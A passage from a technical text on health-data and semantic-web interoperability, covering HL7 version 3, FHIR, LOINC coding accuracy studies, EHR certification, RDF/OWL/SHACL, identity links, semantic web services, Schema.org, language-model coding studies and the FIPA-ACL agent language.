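A problem raised on HL7's own email lists seems more serious for a receiver. In an email quoted in HL7 Watch's *HL7 is brooken* (2009), Lloyd McKenzie, who worked on version 3's methods, wrote that converting a laboratory message into the RIM's generic form would be easy, but that many of the models were so loosely constrained that software might find no single correct way to convert it back. A receiver could therefore be unsure how to interpret two messages even if both came from the same model.

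By 2011, national exchanges in England, the Netherlands, Finland and Estonia used version 3 messages, as did parts of Canada, but few US organisations did. Version 3's main success was the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), a format for whole documents such as discharge summaries. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, a 2026 comparison of HL7's standards, attributes its success partly to doctors being able to read a CDA document even if their software could not process all of its coded data.

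Grahame Grieve, another version 3 developer, concluded in Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011) that version 3 worked for organisations with enough money and skill but had failed as a general standard. The design process imposed consistency on the messages, but most of the inconsistency came from health care. The process also required nearly all the modelling up front, because later changes were too costly. Grieve wrote that version 3 had achieved "semantic interoperability but not clinical interoperability", which seems to mean that systems could structure an entry the same way while doctors still recorded care differently.

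### A glucose result in FHIR

In August 2011 Grieve proposed a replacement. Grieve (2011), in *Letter to RFH Readers*, took a simple web interface from outside health care as a starting point and built a specification that could handle laboratory reports. This became FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides health data into small units called resources, such as a patient or an observation. Suppose that a laboratory in Toronto reports a glucose result to a doctor in Boston:

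```json
{"resourceType": "Observation",
 "status": "final",
 "code": {"coding": [{"system": "http://loinc.org",
                      "code": "15074-8"}]},
 "subject": {"reference": "Patient/123"},
 "valueQuantity": {"value": 5.5, "unit": "mmol/L",
                   "system": "http://unitsofmeasure.org",
                   "code": "mmol/L"}}
```

The `code` field identifies the test and the code system, so the receiver does not have to guess whose code it is. A LOINC code specifies up to six things: the substance, the kind of quantity, the timing, the specimen, the scale and sometimes the method. Code 15074-8 stands for glucose in blood in moles per volume, and 2339-0 for glucose in blood in mass per volume. A program can therefore tell a blood test from a urine test, and it can detect a unit that does not suit the code. It cannot detect that the laboratory picked the wrong code and a unit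 to match. (When the result is a word, such as "positive", the laboratory can code the answer in SNOMED CT, a large code system for clinical terms.)

The unit comes from UCUM, the Unified Code for Units of Measure, a standard way for software to write units. A program can use UCUM to convert grams to milligrams, but the doctor in Boston expects mg/dL, and converting moles to milligrams depends on the substance. The LOINC code identifies the substance as glucose, which has a mass of about 180 grams per mole, so the program multiplies 5.5 mmol/L by 18 and gets 99 mg/dL. For cholesterol it would multiply by about 38.7. If the laboratory had mislabelled 5.5 as mg/dL, the message would still be valid, though a range check would catch such an extremely low glucose level.

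The `status` field shows whether a result is final, preliminary, corrected or entered in error, so a receiver can avoid treating a preliminary result as final. It does not protect a hospital that copied a result before the laboratory withdrew it and never checked again.

The `subject` field points to the patient's record. Software can check that `Patient/123` exists and is a patient record, but not that the blood came from that person. The reference is also relative to the server that holds it. If the Boston hospital copies the result without changing the reference, `Patient/123` may refer to somebody else on its server.

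### Bindings, modifiers and profiles

FHIR connects a coded field to a list of codes, and the binding strength determines how closely a sender has to follow the list:

| Binding strength | Rule | Example | What a validator can detect | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required | The code must be on the list | The status of a result | "done" in place of "final" | A preliminary result marked "final" |
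| Extensible | The code must be on the list if one there fits | The test code in US Core | A code from outside the list | Someone has to judge whether a listed code would have fitted |
| Preferred | Senders should use the list but need not | The category of a result in base FHIR | A departure from the recommendation, which is not an error | Two senders use different lists |
| Example | The list only illustrates the kind of code | The test code in base FHIR | Nothing about the choice of code | The sender uses a local code that the receiver does not know |

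Base FHIR therefore accepts the local code `GLU`, just as version 2 did.

Some fields change the meaning of the data around them, and FHIR marks these as modifiers, which a receiver must not ignore. A result's status is a modifier because the value `entered-in-error` invalidates the whole result. Another is the comparator in a quantity. If a laboratory's instrument cannot measure glucose above 33.3 mmol/L, it can send 33.3 with the comparator `>`. A receiver that dropped the comparator would record 33.3 when the true level might be much higher.

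An organisation can also define its own modifier as an extension. A receiver that does not recognise the extension must refuse the data or attach a warning to whatever it does with them. A2A, by contrast, advises clients to ignore unknown fields. A `dry_run` field that worked like a modifier extension would have stopped the travel company's server from cancelling the flight. But a validator that examines only the message cannot check whether the receiver followed the rule, so someone has to test the receiver as well.

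A profile narrows a resource for a particular use. US Core, the baseline set of profiles for US systems, requires a laboratory result to refer to a patient, which base FHIR leaves optional. A result normally needs either a value or a reason for its absence, which separates "unknown" from "not applicable"; the hotel's empty resort fee could mean either. US Core also strengthens the test code's binding from example to extensible, using a list of LOINC codes. A validator can therefore reject a result with no patient and flag the code `GLU`, but a result with the wrong patient or the wrong LOINC code still passes.

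### How well laboratories choose their codes

Lin, Vreeman and colleagues studied three large US institutions that had voluntarily mapped 9,027 of their own tests to LOINC. They reviewed 884 of the mappings by hand. Four tests had been mapped to completely unrelated codes. Two of these were counts of epithelial cells in urine, which someone had abbreviated to "EPI CELL-UR" and mapped to epinephrine, a hormone. Another 36 tests had an error in at least one of LOINC's six properties. For example, one institution had mapped a glucose test taken 30 minutes after a 75-gram dose to a code that did not specify the dose.

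That is an error rate of 4.5%, and the true rate may be higher because the reviewers lacked the information to confirm the specimen for 562 tests. The three institutions were also unusually well prepared. Lin (2014), in *Auditing the Use of LOINC to Support Interoperability Across Three Large Institutions*, notes that all three had supplied test catalogues for the first version of LOINC.

A correct code does not specify the result's unit. At the same institutions, *Investigating the semantic interoperability of laboratory data exchanged using LOINC codes* (Lin, Vreeman and Huff, 2011) found that units were often missing, spelled differently or different in scale.

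Test manufacturers could help, since they know what their products measure. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the LOINC codes that three manufacturers recommended with the codes that five US medical centres used for the same tests. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%). One centre agreed with the manufacturers on all 29 of its tests, while another disagreed on more than half of nearly 200. Codes differed for three of 14 COVID-19 tests, even though the US government had ordered laboratories to use a published mapping for those tests.

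When the codes differ, the medical centre may be wrong, the manufacturer may have erred, or the two codes may be close variants. Whatever the cause, software that searches for one code will miss results filed under the other. Cholan and colleagues concluded that publishing the recommended codes was not enough. The *LIDR White Paper* from APHL, an association of public health laboratories, says that outside public health there is no "LOINC police" to check the codes.

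Even results with the same correct code may not be comparable. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* describes tests that gave very different results at two institutions, although both had correctly used the same LOINC codes. The manufacturers had not calibrated those tests to a common material. A doctor comparing a patient's results from the two institutions could mistake a difference between instruments for a change in the patient's health.

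Software can repair some errors by checking the code, the unit and the value against one another. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, did this for 6.34 billion laboratory records of cancer patients held by their employer, the data company ConcertAI. If a record has the code for glucose by mass but the unit mmol/L, their software changes the code to 15074-8. If the unit is g/dL, the software checks the value. A glucose level of 0.1 g/dL is plausible, so the software converts it to 100 mg/dL. A level of 100 g/dL is impossible, so the software treats the unit as mg/dL with the "m" left out.

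Before the repair, 73.1% of the records had the preferred unit for their code, and afterwards 99.7% did. Some of the records without the preferred unit were harmless, because they used a synonym or a unit that a program can easily convert. The 99.7% figure shows only that the records agree with the team's own tables, not that every value is correct.

This method is well suited to glucose. The team's plausible range is 40 to 400 mg/dL, or about 2.2 to 22.2 mmol/L, so no number is plausible in both units. With winter temperatures, the same number could be plausible in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. However, the glucose range also excludes some true results, since a person with uncontrolled diabetes can exceed 400 mg/dL.

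LOINC codes are hard to check by eye. The article by Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson prints three different codes for glucose by mass in blood, one of which it also gives for platelets. LOINC codes end in a check digit that catches many typing errors, but all three codes have correct check digits.

### Payments, certification and test tools

The US government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt such standards. A 2009 law offered incentives for using certified electronic record systems, and by 2014 the programme had paid out $21 billion. About 78% of office-based doctors and 85% of hospitals used certified systems. In the programme's second stage, which began in 2014, those systems had to produce documents in C-CDA, a set of templates based on CDA, and developers had to pass an official validator to be certified.

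D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, collected 91 documents produced by 21 EHR products, most of them certified, and inspected one from each product by hand. They recorded 615 errors and variations in areas such as allergies, medications and test results. In one document, a drug had the code for penicillin but the name codeine, so a program using the code and a doctor reading the name would have identified different drugs. In another, a dose of "40 mg" should have been "1", because the drug code already referred to a tablet.

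Optional fields accounted for 161 of the 615 observations, more than any other category. If a document left out how often to take a medicine, the receiver could not tell whether the doctor had not recorded it or the product had not exported it.

Ten of the 21 products passed the official validator without errors. D'Amore and colleagues also used a scorecard that checked codes and units. Scores averaged 63% and ranged from 23% to 100%. The two tools' results were uncorrelated, so passing the official test did not indicate how well a product used codes. Several developers said they had focused more on passing the validator than on whether other systems could use the data.

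Some of the 615 observations are variations that the standard allowed, not errors. The patients were fictional, and the developers had volunteered or published their samples. D'Amore and colleagues expected real documents to be worse. They recommended that certification also check codes against the code systems and that regulators require systems to fill in data they hold. The Sequoia Project, which supports health data exchange in the US, began its own content testing in 2018. *How Carequality, The Sequoia Project, and eHealth Exchange Support the Interoperable Exchange* lists optional fields and inconsistent terminology among the problems this testing was meant to address.

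Regulation then did the same for FHIR. A 2020 federal rule gave developers of certified systems until the end of 2022 to provide data through FHIR Release 4 and US Core. Certifiers check these systems with a test tool called Inferno. A later rule gave developers until the start of 2026 to move to a newer version of US Core. In the European Union, a law creating a European Health Data Space took effect in March 2025, and its requirements for exchanging laboratory results apply from 2031. HL7 Europe (2026) announced votes in March on two FHIR guides for the data space, one for imaging reports and one for the programming interface.

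Release 4, from 2018, was the first version of FHIR with normative content, meaning parts that HL7 promises to keep stable. Release 5 added none, according to HL7's *R6 Ballot (1st Draft)*. Parker told Canadian developers in *HL7 International Jan 2026 Ballot Package for Download* that the January 2026 vote included the final normative content for Release 6. According to HL7's *ballot intro*, HL7 has moved some material out of that release, partly because few developers had experience with it. Version 3's designers, by contrast, had tried to complete the model before anyone used it.

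### FHIR data and language models in recent studies

Recent studies suggest that structural validity is no longer the main difficulty. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* (October 2026) reports that all 2,317 FHIR resources in its test on real patient data passed basic validation. But the data lacked the diagnoses, laboratory results and other details needed for 19 of the 39 quality indicators, and the study did not establish whether the remaining resources preserved the meaning of the original records.

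*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a test in November that connected MedROAD, a program for hospital bedsides, to a live server running the record system OpenEMR. The developers found several faults, none of which caused an error message or an empty result. In each case the program calculated a plausible output from the wrong input. All 163 unit tests and the accuracy measurements on a research database had missed the faults, because neither used the codes and units of a live server. The developers recommend testing against each particular server, much as NASA's investigators wanted the orbiter's two programs tested together.

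Organisations also interpret the same profile differently. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, a study of prescribing data from German university hospitals, gives this as one reason the hospitals' results varied so widely. Data may also never reach the doctor. In *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians*, a US survey from November 2025, fewer than a third of family doctors said they often received outside information automatically, and many of those who did had trouble finding or using it.

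Language models could take over some of the coding. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. A search engine retrieved candidates for each expression from 73,563 labelled concepts, and the model picked a code from a classification used in primary care. Twenty-eight models scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing codes, and ten scored above 0.85. Newer models have since replaced top scorers such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and probably do better. A better search engine alone could add up to four points, because the model can choose only from the codes retrieved for it.

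Some developers prefer not to let a model write codes. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a collection of artificial patient records, used a model to propose diagnoses but discarded every SNOMED CT identifier it suggested. Ordinary software assigned LOINC codes by matching names, and it found a code for only 1,009 of 3,488 laboratory findings (28.9%). Most of the others were conclusions, such as a type of acidosis, that belong in SNOMED CT rather than LOINC. For diagnoses, the software accepted the model's code if it was in the official billing table. Otherwise, the software looked for a code whose description matched the name of the diagnosis, and if it found none, it kept the model's code and flagged it. This process replaced or flagged invented codes, but a real code for the wrong disease could pass unnoticed.

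Neither study tested whether a model can query a FHIR server and interpret the answer. An agent doing so would have to notice the status, comparator and unit. The faults in the OpenEMR test suggest that a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

### Which guarantees held

| Retrofit | Time | Result | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOINC codes in existing messages | Since 1994 | Widely used, but laboratories still choose different codes for the same test | Each laboratory has to map its tests and maintain the mapping |
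| One reference model | 1996 to about 2011 | A few national systems used it, and CDA outlived the messages | Years of expert modelling, and messages that were expensive to implement |
| FHIR with profiles | Since 2011 | US law made it compulsory for certified systems by the end of 2022 | Developers have to support and test each new profile version |

The guarantees that held best are those a validator can check and a regulator requires, such as a status from a fixed list and a reference to a patient. HL7 was 35 years old when the US deadline for FHIR arrived. The $21 billion in incentives went toward adopting whole record systems, so it is more than the price of shared meaning alone. Without it, developers would have had much less reason to implement the standards.

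Version 3 probably failed more because of its cost than the confusion Smith and Ceusters found. FHIR largely avoids the problem in their medication example with two status codes for a prescription, `stopped` and `entered-in-error`. Its designers did not need a complete theory of records to add them.

The choice of code remains the weak point after more than 30 years of LOINC. Certifiers could extend their tests to compare each code with its unit and value, as ConcertAI's software does. That would be far cheaper than another standard, and it would probably change what developers send, because they built so closely to the last validator.

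## Ontologies and the semantic web

The definitions in a code system such as LOINC are mainly for people to read. The semantic web, a project that took shape around 2000, aimed to publish definitions that programs could reason with. Petrova and colleagues recount that its researchers imagined personal agents that would schedule meetings by exchanging machine-readable information across websites.

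### Facts as triples

RDF, the Resource Description Framework, states every fact as a triple made up of a subject, a predicate and an object:

```
hotels:harbour-inn  rdf:type         terms:Hotel .
hotels:harbour-inn  terms:locatedIn  places:springfield-il .
```

Each name here is short for a global identifier that looks like a web address, such as `https://places.example/springfield-il`. Springfield, Massachusetts, would have a different one, so a program can combine triples from several companies without confusing the two cities, as long as each sender picks the right identifier.

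JSON-LD is a way to write triples as JSON:

```json
{"@context": {"city": "https://terms.example/locatedIn"},
 "@id": "https://hotels.example/harbour-inn",
 "city": {"@id": "https://places.example/springfield-il"}}
```

The context maps the field name `city` to a global identifier. If another company calls its field `town` and maps it to the same identifier, a program can detect that the two fields are meant to have the same meaning. A program that ignores the context can still read the message as ordinary JSON.

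### Rules that a program can apply

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, became a standard in 2004. It adds logical rules to RDF, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. For instance, if every hotel is a business and the Harbour Inn is a hotel, the reasoner infers that the Harbour Inn is a business.

A reasoner can also find contradictions. In the Boston hotel booking described earlier, the planner sent a request for an offer and the hotel agent took it for an order. Suppose that the two companies had published these rules:

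```
hotel:InstantBooking  rdfs:subClassOf   terms:Order .
terms:Order           owl:disjointWith  planner:OfferRequest .
```

The first rule makes every instant booking an order. The second declares the two classes disjoint, so nothing can be both an order and an offer request. Each agent then records how it understands message 41:

```
msg:41  rdf:type  planner:OfferRequest .
msg:41  rdf:type  hotel:InstantBooking .
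```

The reasoner infers from the hotel's record that message 41 is an order and therefore can't be an offer request. This contradicts the planner's record. An ordinary schema would accept both records, because each is well formed by itself. Comparing the two class names wouldn't reveal the contradiction either, since one thing can belong to many classes.

This check works only if both agents record their interpretations and someone combines the records before the hotel charges the card. It also depends on the second rule, because without that rule the reasoner would detect no contradiction in message 41 being both an order and an offer request.

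### Why an ontology is not a validator

Suppose an airline's ontology has a rule that every passenger has a birth date, and the data about a passenger named Ana don't include one. The airline can't issue her ticket, but a reasoner finds no error. It infers that Ana has a birth date that isn't in the data, because it uses the open-world assumption that a missing statement may still be true. This assumption makes sense on the web, where another site may publish the missing fact later, but it makes the reasoner unsuitable for checking whether a booking form is complete.

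The result is stranger when the data contain too much. Suppose the ontology allows each person only one mother, and Ana's record names two:

```
people:ana  terms:hasMother  people:maria-silva .
people:ana  terms:hasMother  people:m-costa .
```

The reasoner infers that Maria Silva and M. Costa are the same woman. *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics* (Raad, Beek and colleagues, 2018) points out that the web has no central authority that could enforce one name per thing, so any two names may refer to the same person. The reasoner reports a contradiction only if the data also state or imply that the two women are different. If a clerk entered Ana's aunt, M. Costa, by mistake, the reasoner merges her with Ana's mother and gives each woman the other's address.

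(Two birth dates for Ana would be a contradiction if the ontology allowed only one, because a date is a value and 3 May can't be another name for 4 May.)

### SHACL as a retrofit

W3C, the standards body behind RDF and OWL, later added SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a language for checking data. W3C's *Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) publication history* dates the first public draft to October 2015 and the final standard to July 2017, 13 years after OWL.

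A SHACL shape lists conditions that the data must meet. The airline could write this one:

```
ex:PassengerShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass terms:Passenger ;
  sh:property [ sh:path terms:birthDate ; sh:minCount 1 ] ;
  sh:property [ sh:path terms:hasMother ; sh:maxCount 1 ] .
```

SHACL counts what is in the data, so Ana's record now fails twice:

| The data | What an OWL reasoner concludes | What SHACL reports |
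| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana has no birth date | She has one, but it is unknown | A violation, because the minimum is one |
| Ana has two named mothers | The names denote the same woman | A violation, because the maximum is one |
| Calvin works for something that no triple describes as a company | It is a company, if a rule says that people work only for companies | A violation, because the triple is missing |

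The last row adapts an example from the SHACL standard. There, Calvin's birth date is also a violation, because the shape is closed and doesn't list birth dates among the permitted properties. A closed shape would also catch the invented `dry_run` option that led a server to cancel a flight.

SHACL can raise false alarms, whereas OWL can make false inferences. If Maria Silva and M. Costa really are the same woman under two names, the record still fails, and somebody has to investigate. Results can also depend on whether a reasoner has run first, because it could add the missing triple about Calvin's employer and remove the violation. SHACL processors don't have to support such inference, but a shape's author can specify that the check needs it. A processor that can't provide it must then report a failure.

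With both tools, the airline can find missing data and contradictory statements. Neither would notice that Ana's birth date is wrong by a year.

### What logic leaves open

Suppose two hotels share an ontology that requires every stay to have exactly one total, at least as high as the room price. One hotel includes tax in the total and the other doesn't. Both follow the rules, so a reasoner detects no inconsistency, even though their totals mean different things. In the earlier notation, I_s and I_r both satisfy the ontology, but I_s(d) ≠ I_r(d).

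Another rule can separate them. If the total must equal the room price plus tax, and both hotels publish all three numbers, the second hotel's data will contradict the rule. But the hotels could still disagree about whether "tax" covers a city's tourist levy. Each new rule relates a term to other terms and excludes some interpretations, but it rarely leaves only one.

*Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)* (de Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues, 2005) repeats a widely used definition of an ontology as a "formal explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". The hotels can make their concept of a total formal and explicit by publishing rules, but they need other means, such as comparing a real bill, to establish that they share it.

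### Identity links

When two datasets use different names for one thing, a publisher can link the names with the OWL property `owl:sameAs`. If one booking site lists the Harbour Inn as BX-204 and another lists it as 774120, such a link would let the cautious traveller see that the backup hotel is the same as the first.

The link makes everything true of one name true of the other. Links also form chains, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. If the two sites charge 180 and 200 for a room and attach the price directly to the hotel, a reasoner will conclude that both prices apply on both sites. Saïs, Pernelle and Symeonidou, in *Knowledge Graph Completion Part 3*, give a similar example of two medicines that are chemically the same but have different prices because different companies make them.

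Publishers often use the property more loosely than that. Halpin and colleagues examined this misuse in 2010, related it to old philosophical questions about identity, and proposed 13 properties for describing such links, including a weaker one for things that are merely similar. Later accounts disagree about how many links in their hand-checked sample of 250 were wrong. Raad, Beek and colleagues (2018) report in *Détection de liens d'identité erronés en utilisant la détection de communautés*, the extended French version of their paper, that 21% should have been links between similar or related things, and they credit this figure to a 2015 publication by Halpin's group. Saïs and colleagues give 37%, which they attribute to the 2010 paper, and describe the links as being between books.

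A few bad links can cause many errors. In a 2008 study that the French paper also describes, Jaffri and colleagues looked at 49 authors in a computer science bibliography linked to DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. For 92% of them, the links led to publications they hadn't written.

Raad and colleagues then extracted 558.9 million identity links, covering about 180 million terms, from a 2015 web crawl. They followed the chains of links to find every set of terms that the links treated as names for the same thing. The largest set had 177,794 terms, including Dublin, Coca-Cola and Albert Einstein.

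To find the suspicious links without reading any descriptions, they divided each set into clusters with many links inside and few between them. Each link then received an error degree between 0 and 1. For a link between clusters of sizes m and n, the error degree is

(1/w) × (1 − W/(2mn))

where w is 2 if publishers have stated the link in both directions and 1 otherwise, and W is the sum of w over all links between the two clusters. A one-way link between large clusters that hardly anyone else has connected therefore scores close to 1.

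For example, in the set for Barack Obama, one cluster of 162 terms mostly refers to the man in his various offices, and another of 78 mostly refers to his presidency and administration. Only two one-way links join the clusters, so each link scores 1 − 2/(2 × 162 × 78), or about 0.9999. Both links are wrong because they equate a person with a presidency. Chained with the other links, these two make the 78 terms identical to the other 362 in the set, a total of 28,236 pairs.

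A high score doesn't prove that a link is wrong. In the first Obama cluster, one term links to 161 others, mostly in one direction, and several correct links score 0.9.

Four of the researchers judged a sample of 200 links, with 40 from each fifth of the scale:

| Error degree | Links they could judge | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.4 | 57 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21 | 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 9 | 2 |
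| 0.8 to 1 | 22 | 7 |

Twelve of the 109 links the judges could decide on were wrong, but the sample contained too many high-scoring links for that 11% to apply to the whole web. About 73% of all links score below 0.4, where the researchers found no errors. If 14% to 32% of the remaining 27% are wrong, as in the higher ranges of the sample, the overall rate is roughly 4% to 9%. This estimate is loose because the sample was small and the judges couldn't decide on 91 of the 200 links.

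More than 1.2 million links score 0.99 or above. In a further sample of these, 4 of the 10 links that the researchers could judge were wrong. In the largest set, 15 of 17 were wrong, so the method works best on the sets that already contain the most unrelated things.

### Services described by ontologies

Around 2004, researchers tried to describe web services so precisely that agents could find and use them without a programmer's help. WSDL, the usual description language at the time, covered only the form of messages. According to *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, all the inputs and outputs in Amazon's WSDL description were strings.

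Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004), in *OWL-S*, proposed an ontology in which a provider declares a service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. Their example is a book sale, and MCP has counterparts for some of its parts:

| Part of the description | In the book sale | Nearest equivalent in MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | A credit card number and expiry date | The input schema |
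| Preconditions | The card exists and isn't overdrawn | Free text in the description |
| Outputs | A receipt | The output schema, if there is one |
| Effects | The buyer owns the book, and it moves from the warehouse to the buyer's address | Free text, plus hints such as `destructiveHint` |

Separating outputs from effects would have helped with the flight that the traveller paid for twice. The connection broke after the effect (the charge) but before the output (the confirmation). An agent could have used an OWL-S description of the service to infer that a missing confirmation didn't mean the charge had failed. But the description is only the provider's claim about the service, and OWL-S has no mechanism to stop the second charge.

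Martin and colleagues had trouble fitting preconditions and effects into OWL, so they stored them as quoted text in other logical languages. An ordinary RDF program ignores this text, and an agent needed additional software to reason about it. OWL-S also separated the advertisement for a service from the account of how it works and didn't require the two to match, so a description could contradict itself and remain valid. In an example from the proposal, a service advertised as a travel agent requires book titles and ISBN numbers.

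WSMO, a rival proposal from 2005, split the description further. wsmo4j's *Interface Capability* (2005), part of the documentation for a WSMO programming library, lists preconditions, assumptions, postconditions and effects. Preconditions and postconditions concern information, such as a valid card number, while assumptions and effects concern the world, such as money in the account. WSMO also described the user's goal separately from the service and included mediators, components that translate between different terminologies or procedures. De Bruijn and colleagues thus expected the two sides to use different ontologies, but someone still had to write the mediator.

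Few of these descriptions appeared in public. For *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing used a search engine to look for them from January 2007 to early 2008. They found 1,439 valid descriptions in OWL-S, WSMO's language and two lighter formats, but only 65 were outside test collections that researchers had built for experiments. In December 2007 the same engine found about 600 ordinary WSDL descriptions. Companies may have had more semantic descriptions on internal systems, which the engine couldn't search.

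One reason is that the descriptions came too early. Uschold, a researcher at Boeing, wrote in 2004 that "you have to learn to walk before you can run", since large companies had barely begun to use ordinary web services. Klusch and Zhing blamed a lack of easy tools. Incentives were probably also a problem, because a provider had to write a long formal description before any agents existed that could bring in customers, and developers had little reason to build such agents while there were few services to find. Research continued, and by Petrova and colleagues' count, the share of computer science publications about semantic web services peaked in 2008.

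### Markup that search engines rewarded

Schema.org solved the incentive problem for web pages. Bing, Google and Yahoo launched it in 2011 as a vocabulary for describing things such as events, products and recipes in a page's markup. A restaurant that added the markup could get a more detailed entry in search results, so its owner benefited immediately.

Guha, Brickley and Macbeth report in *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web* that by 2015 about 31% of pages in a sample of 10 billion had Schema.org markup, up from 22% a year earlier. They work for Google and Microsoft, which back the vocabulary, and they counted pages with markup whether or not it was correct. According to Dublin Core's *Schema.org*, over 45 million web domains used the vocabulary in 2024.

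The designers of Schema.org deliberately kept its definitions loose to make publishing easy, leaving the harder work to the companies that read the data. Website owners don't have to agree on identifiers for hotels or musicians. They describe each one as fully as they can, and the search engine matches descriptions that refer to the same one. The vocabulary includes a `sameAs` property, but few sites use it. Guha and colleagues also assumed that nobody reads long specifications, so their documentation consists largely of examples to copy.

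Definitions changed in response to use. When libraries wanted to describe lending, the project clarified that an "offer" often involves no payment. The libraries therefore didn't need a new term, but an agent that finds an offer can no longer infer that payment is required.

This looseness does little harm in a search engine, because if it misreads a concert's start time, the user can click through and see the right one. An agent that makes the same mistake and buys a ticket has already spent the money, so it would need to do more of the checking that schema.org leaves to whoever reads the data.

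### Matching ontologies with language models

Companies with different ontologies need to know which of their terms correspond. Finding these correspondences is called ontology matching, and researchers have compared matching programs in an annual campaign since 2004.

*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to assist an existing matcher, LogMap. LogMap handles the clear cases itself and passes only the uncertain pairs to the model. In one such pair, "alveolus epithelium" belongs to the category "lung epithelium" in one ontology, and "Alveolar_Epithelium" belongs to "Epithelium" in the other. Given this information, the model answers true or false to whether the two terms mean the same thing.

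Asking the models only about doubtful pairs keeps the cost down. The largest task joined medical ontologies with 79,049 and 122,521 entries, which makes about 9.7 billion possible pairs. The small commercial models used in the main tests cost one to four cents per thousand questions, so asking about every pair would have cost about $97,000 to $387,000.

The combination ranked in the top two overall in the 2025 campaign's biomedical ontology track. The researchers used GPT-4o Mini and several versions of Gemini Flash. Current models are far stronger and would probably do better.

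This is the closest available evidence on whether models can match fields between two companies' schemas, but the task was easier in one respect. Medical ontologies provide parent categories and often synonyms, which the researchers could include in the question. A tool's field called `total` may come with no context.

### Did the semantic web fail?

The semantic web failed at its most ambitious goal, which was for agents to find and use services by reasoning over formal descriptions. Petrova and colleagues conclude that such systems remained largely confined to research prototypes and closed platforms. They partly blame the problems of annotation and agreement mentioned earlier, but they consider the agents themselves the main bottleneck because those agents couldn't reason well enough to make the effort worthwhile.

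Guha and colleagues give reasons to think the semantic web survived in other forms. Schema.org uses RDF's data model and spread to millions of sites. Libraries, governments and the life sciences publish linked data, which is RDF data with a global identifier for every entity, though the practice has hardly spread beyond fields that employ professional information managers. Knowledge graphs, such as the one Google introduced in 2012 to support its search results, also store facts as typed relations between entities. Google matches new data to existing entries before adding it, which avoids much of the trouble with identity links.

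The parts of the semantic web that survived are mostly the data format and the shared vocabularies, with much less of the logic. Guha and colleagues are sceptical of "premature formalism" and think search was a better way to get data for personal assistants than designing languages for intelligent agents. That seems right about how vocabularies spread, but it leaves open whether agents that spend money need stricter definitions than search engines do.

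If Petrova and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, formal descriptions might be more useful now than in 2004, because a language model can read a precondition without special software and could help a developer write one. The provider would still have to make sure the precondition was accurate.

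## Earlier agent languages with formal semantics

An ontology defines the terms in a message, but not what the sender is doing by sending it. In the Boston booking, a hotel agent treated a request for an offer as an order. In the 1990s, researchers built agent languages to prevent this kind of mistake. They required every message to name its speech act, a term from philosophy for an action that someone performs by saying something, such as asking or promising.

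KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a US defence research programme in the early 1990s. A KQML message named an act, such as `tell` or `ask-if`, and had fields for the content, its language and its ontology. At first the acts had only informal descriptions, and projects developed incompatible dialects. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities with 56 members in 2002, tried to prevent this by formally defining each act in its own language, FIPA-ACL. It based FIPA-ACL on a language from France Télécom.

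### A message and its parts

In FIPA-ACL, a fruit seller could make an offer like this:

```
(propose
  :sender     (agent-identifier :name seller)
  :receiver   (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :content    "((action (agent-identifier :name seller)
                  (sell plum 50))
                (= (price plum) 5))"
  :language   fipa-sl
  :ontology   fruit-market
  :reply-with offer-7)
```

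| Part | What it states |
| --- | --- |
| `propose` | The speech act, which FIPA calls the performative |
| `:sender`, `:receiver` | Who performs the act, and towards whom |
| `:content` | The action on offer and the condition attached to it |
| `:language` | The notation of the content, here FIPA's own logical language |
| `:ontology` | The vocabulary that defines `plum`, `sell` and `price` |
| `:reply-with` | A label that the buyer should cite in its answer |

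The message structure standard from FIPA (2002) defines 13 such parts and requires only the performative. A companion standard, the *Communicative Act Library* from FIPA (2002), defines 22 acts and contains the example this offer is based on. FIPA explains in English that the seller is offering 50 boxes of plums for $5. Neither the boxes nor the dollars appear in the message, so the `fruit-market` ontology would have to supply them. A buyer that took 5 as the price of each box would expect to pay $250.

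### The formal meaning of inform

The act `inform` is the basis for most of the others. FIPA defines it like this:

```
<i, inform (j, φ)>
  FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE: B_j φ
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| i, j | The sender and the receiver |
| φ | The proposition that i sends to j |
| FP | Feasibility preconditions, which must hold before i can perform the act |
| RE | Rational effect, which is what i is trying to achieve |
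| B_i φ | i believes φ |
| Bif_j φ | j believes φ or believes that φ is false |
| Uif_j φ | j is unsure about φ, but thinks either φ or its opposite more likely |
| ¬, ∧, ∨ | Not, and, or |

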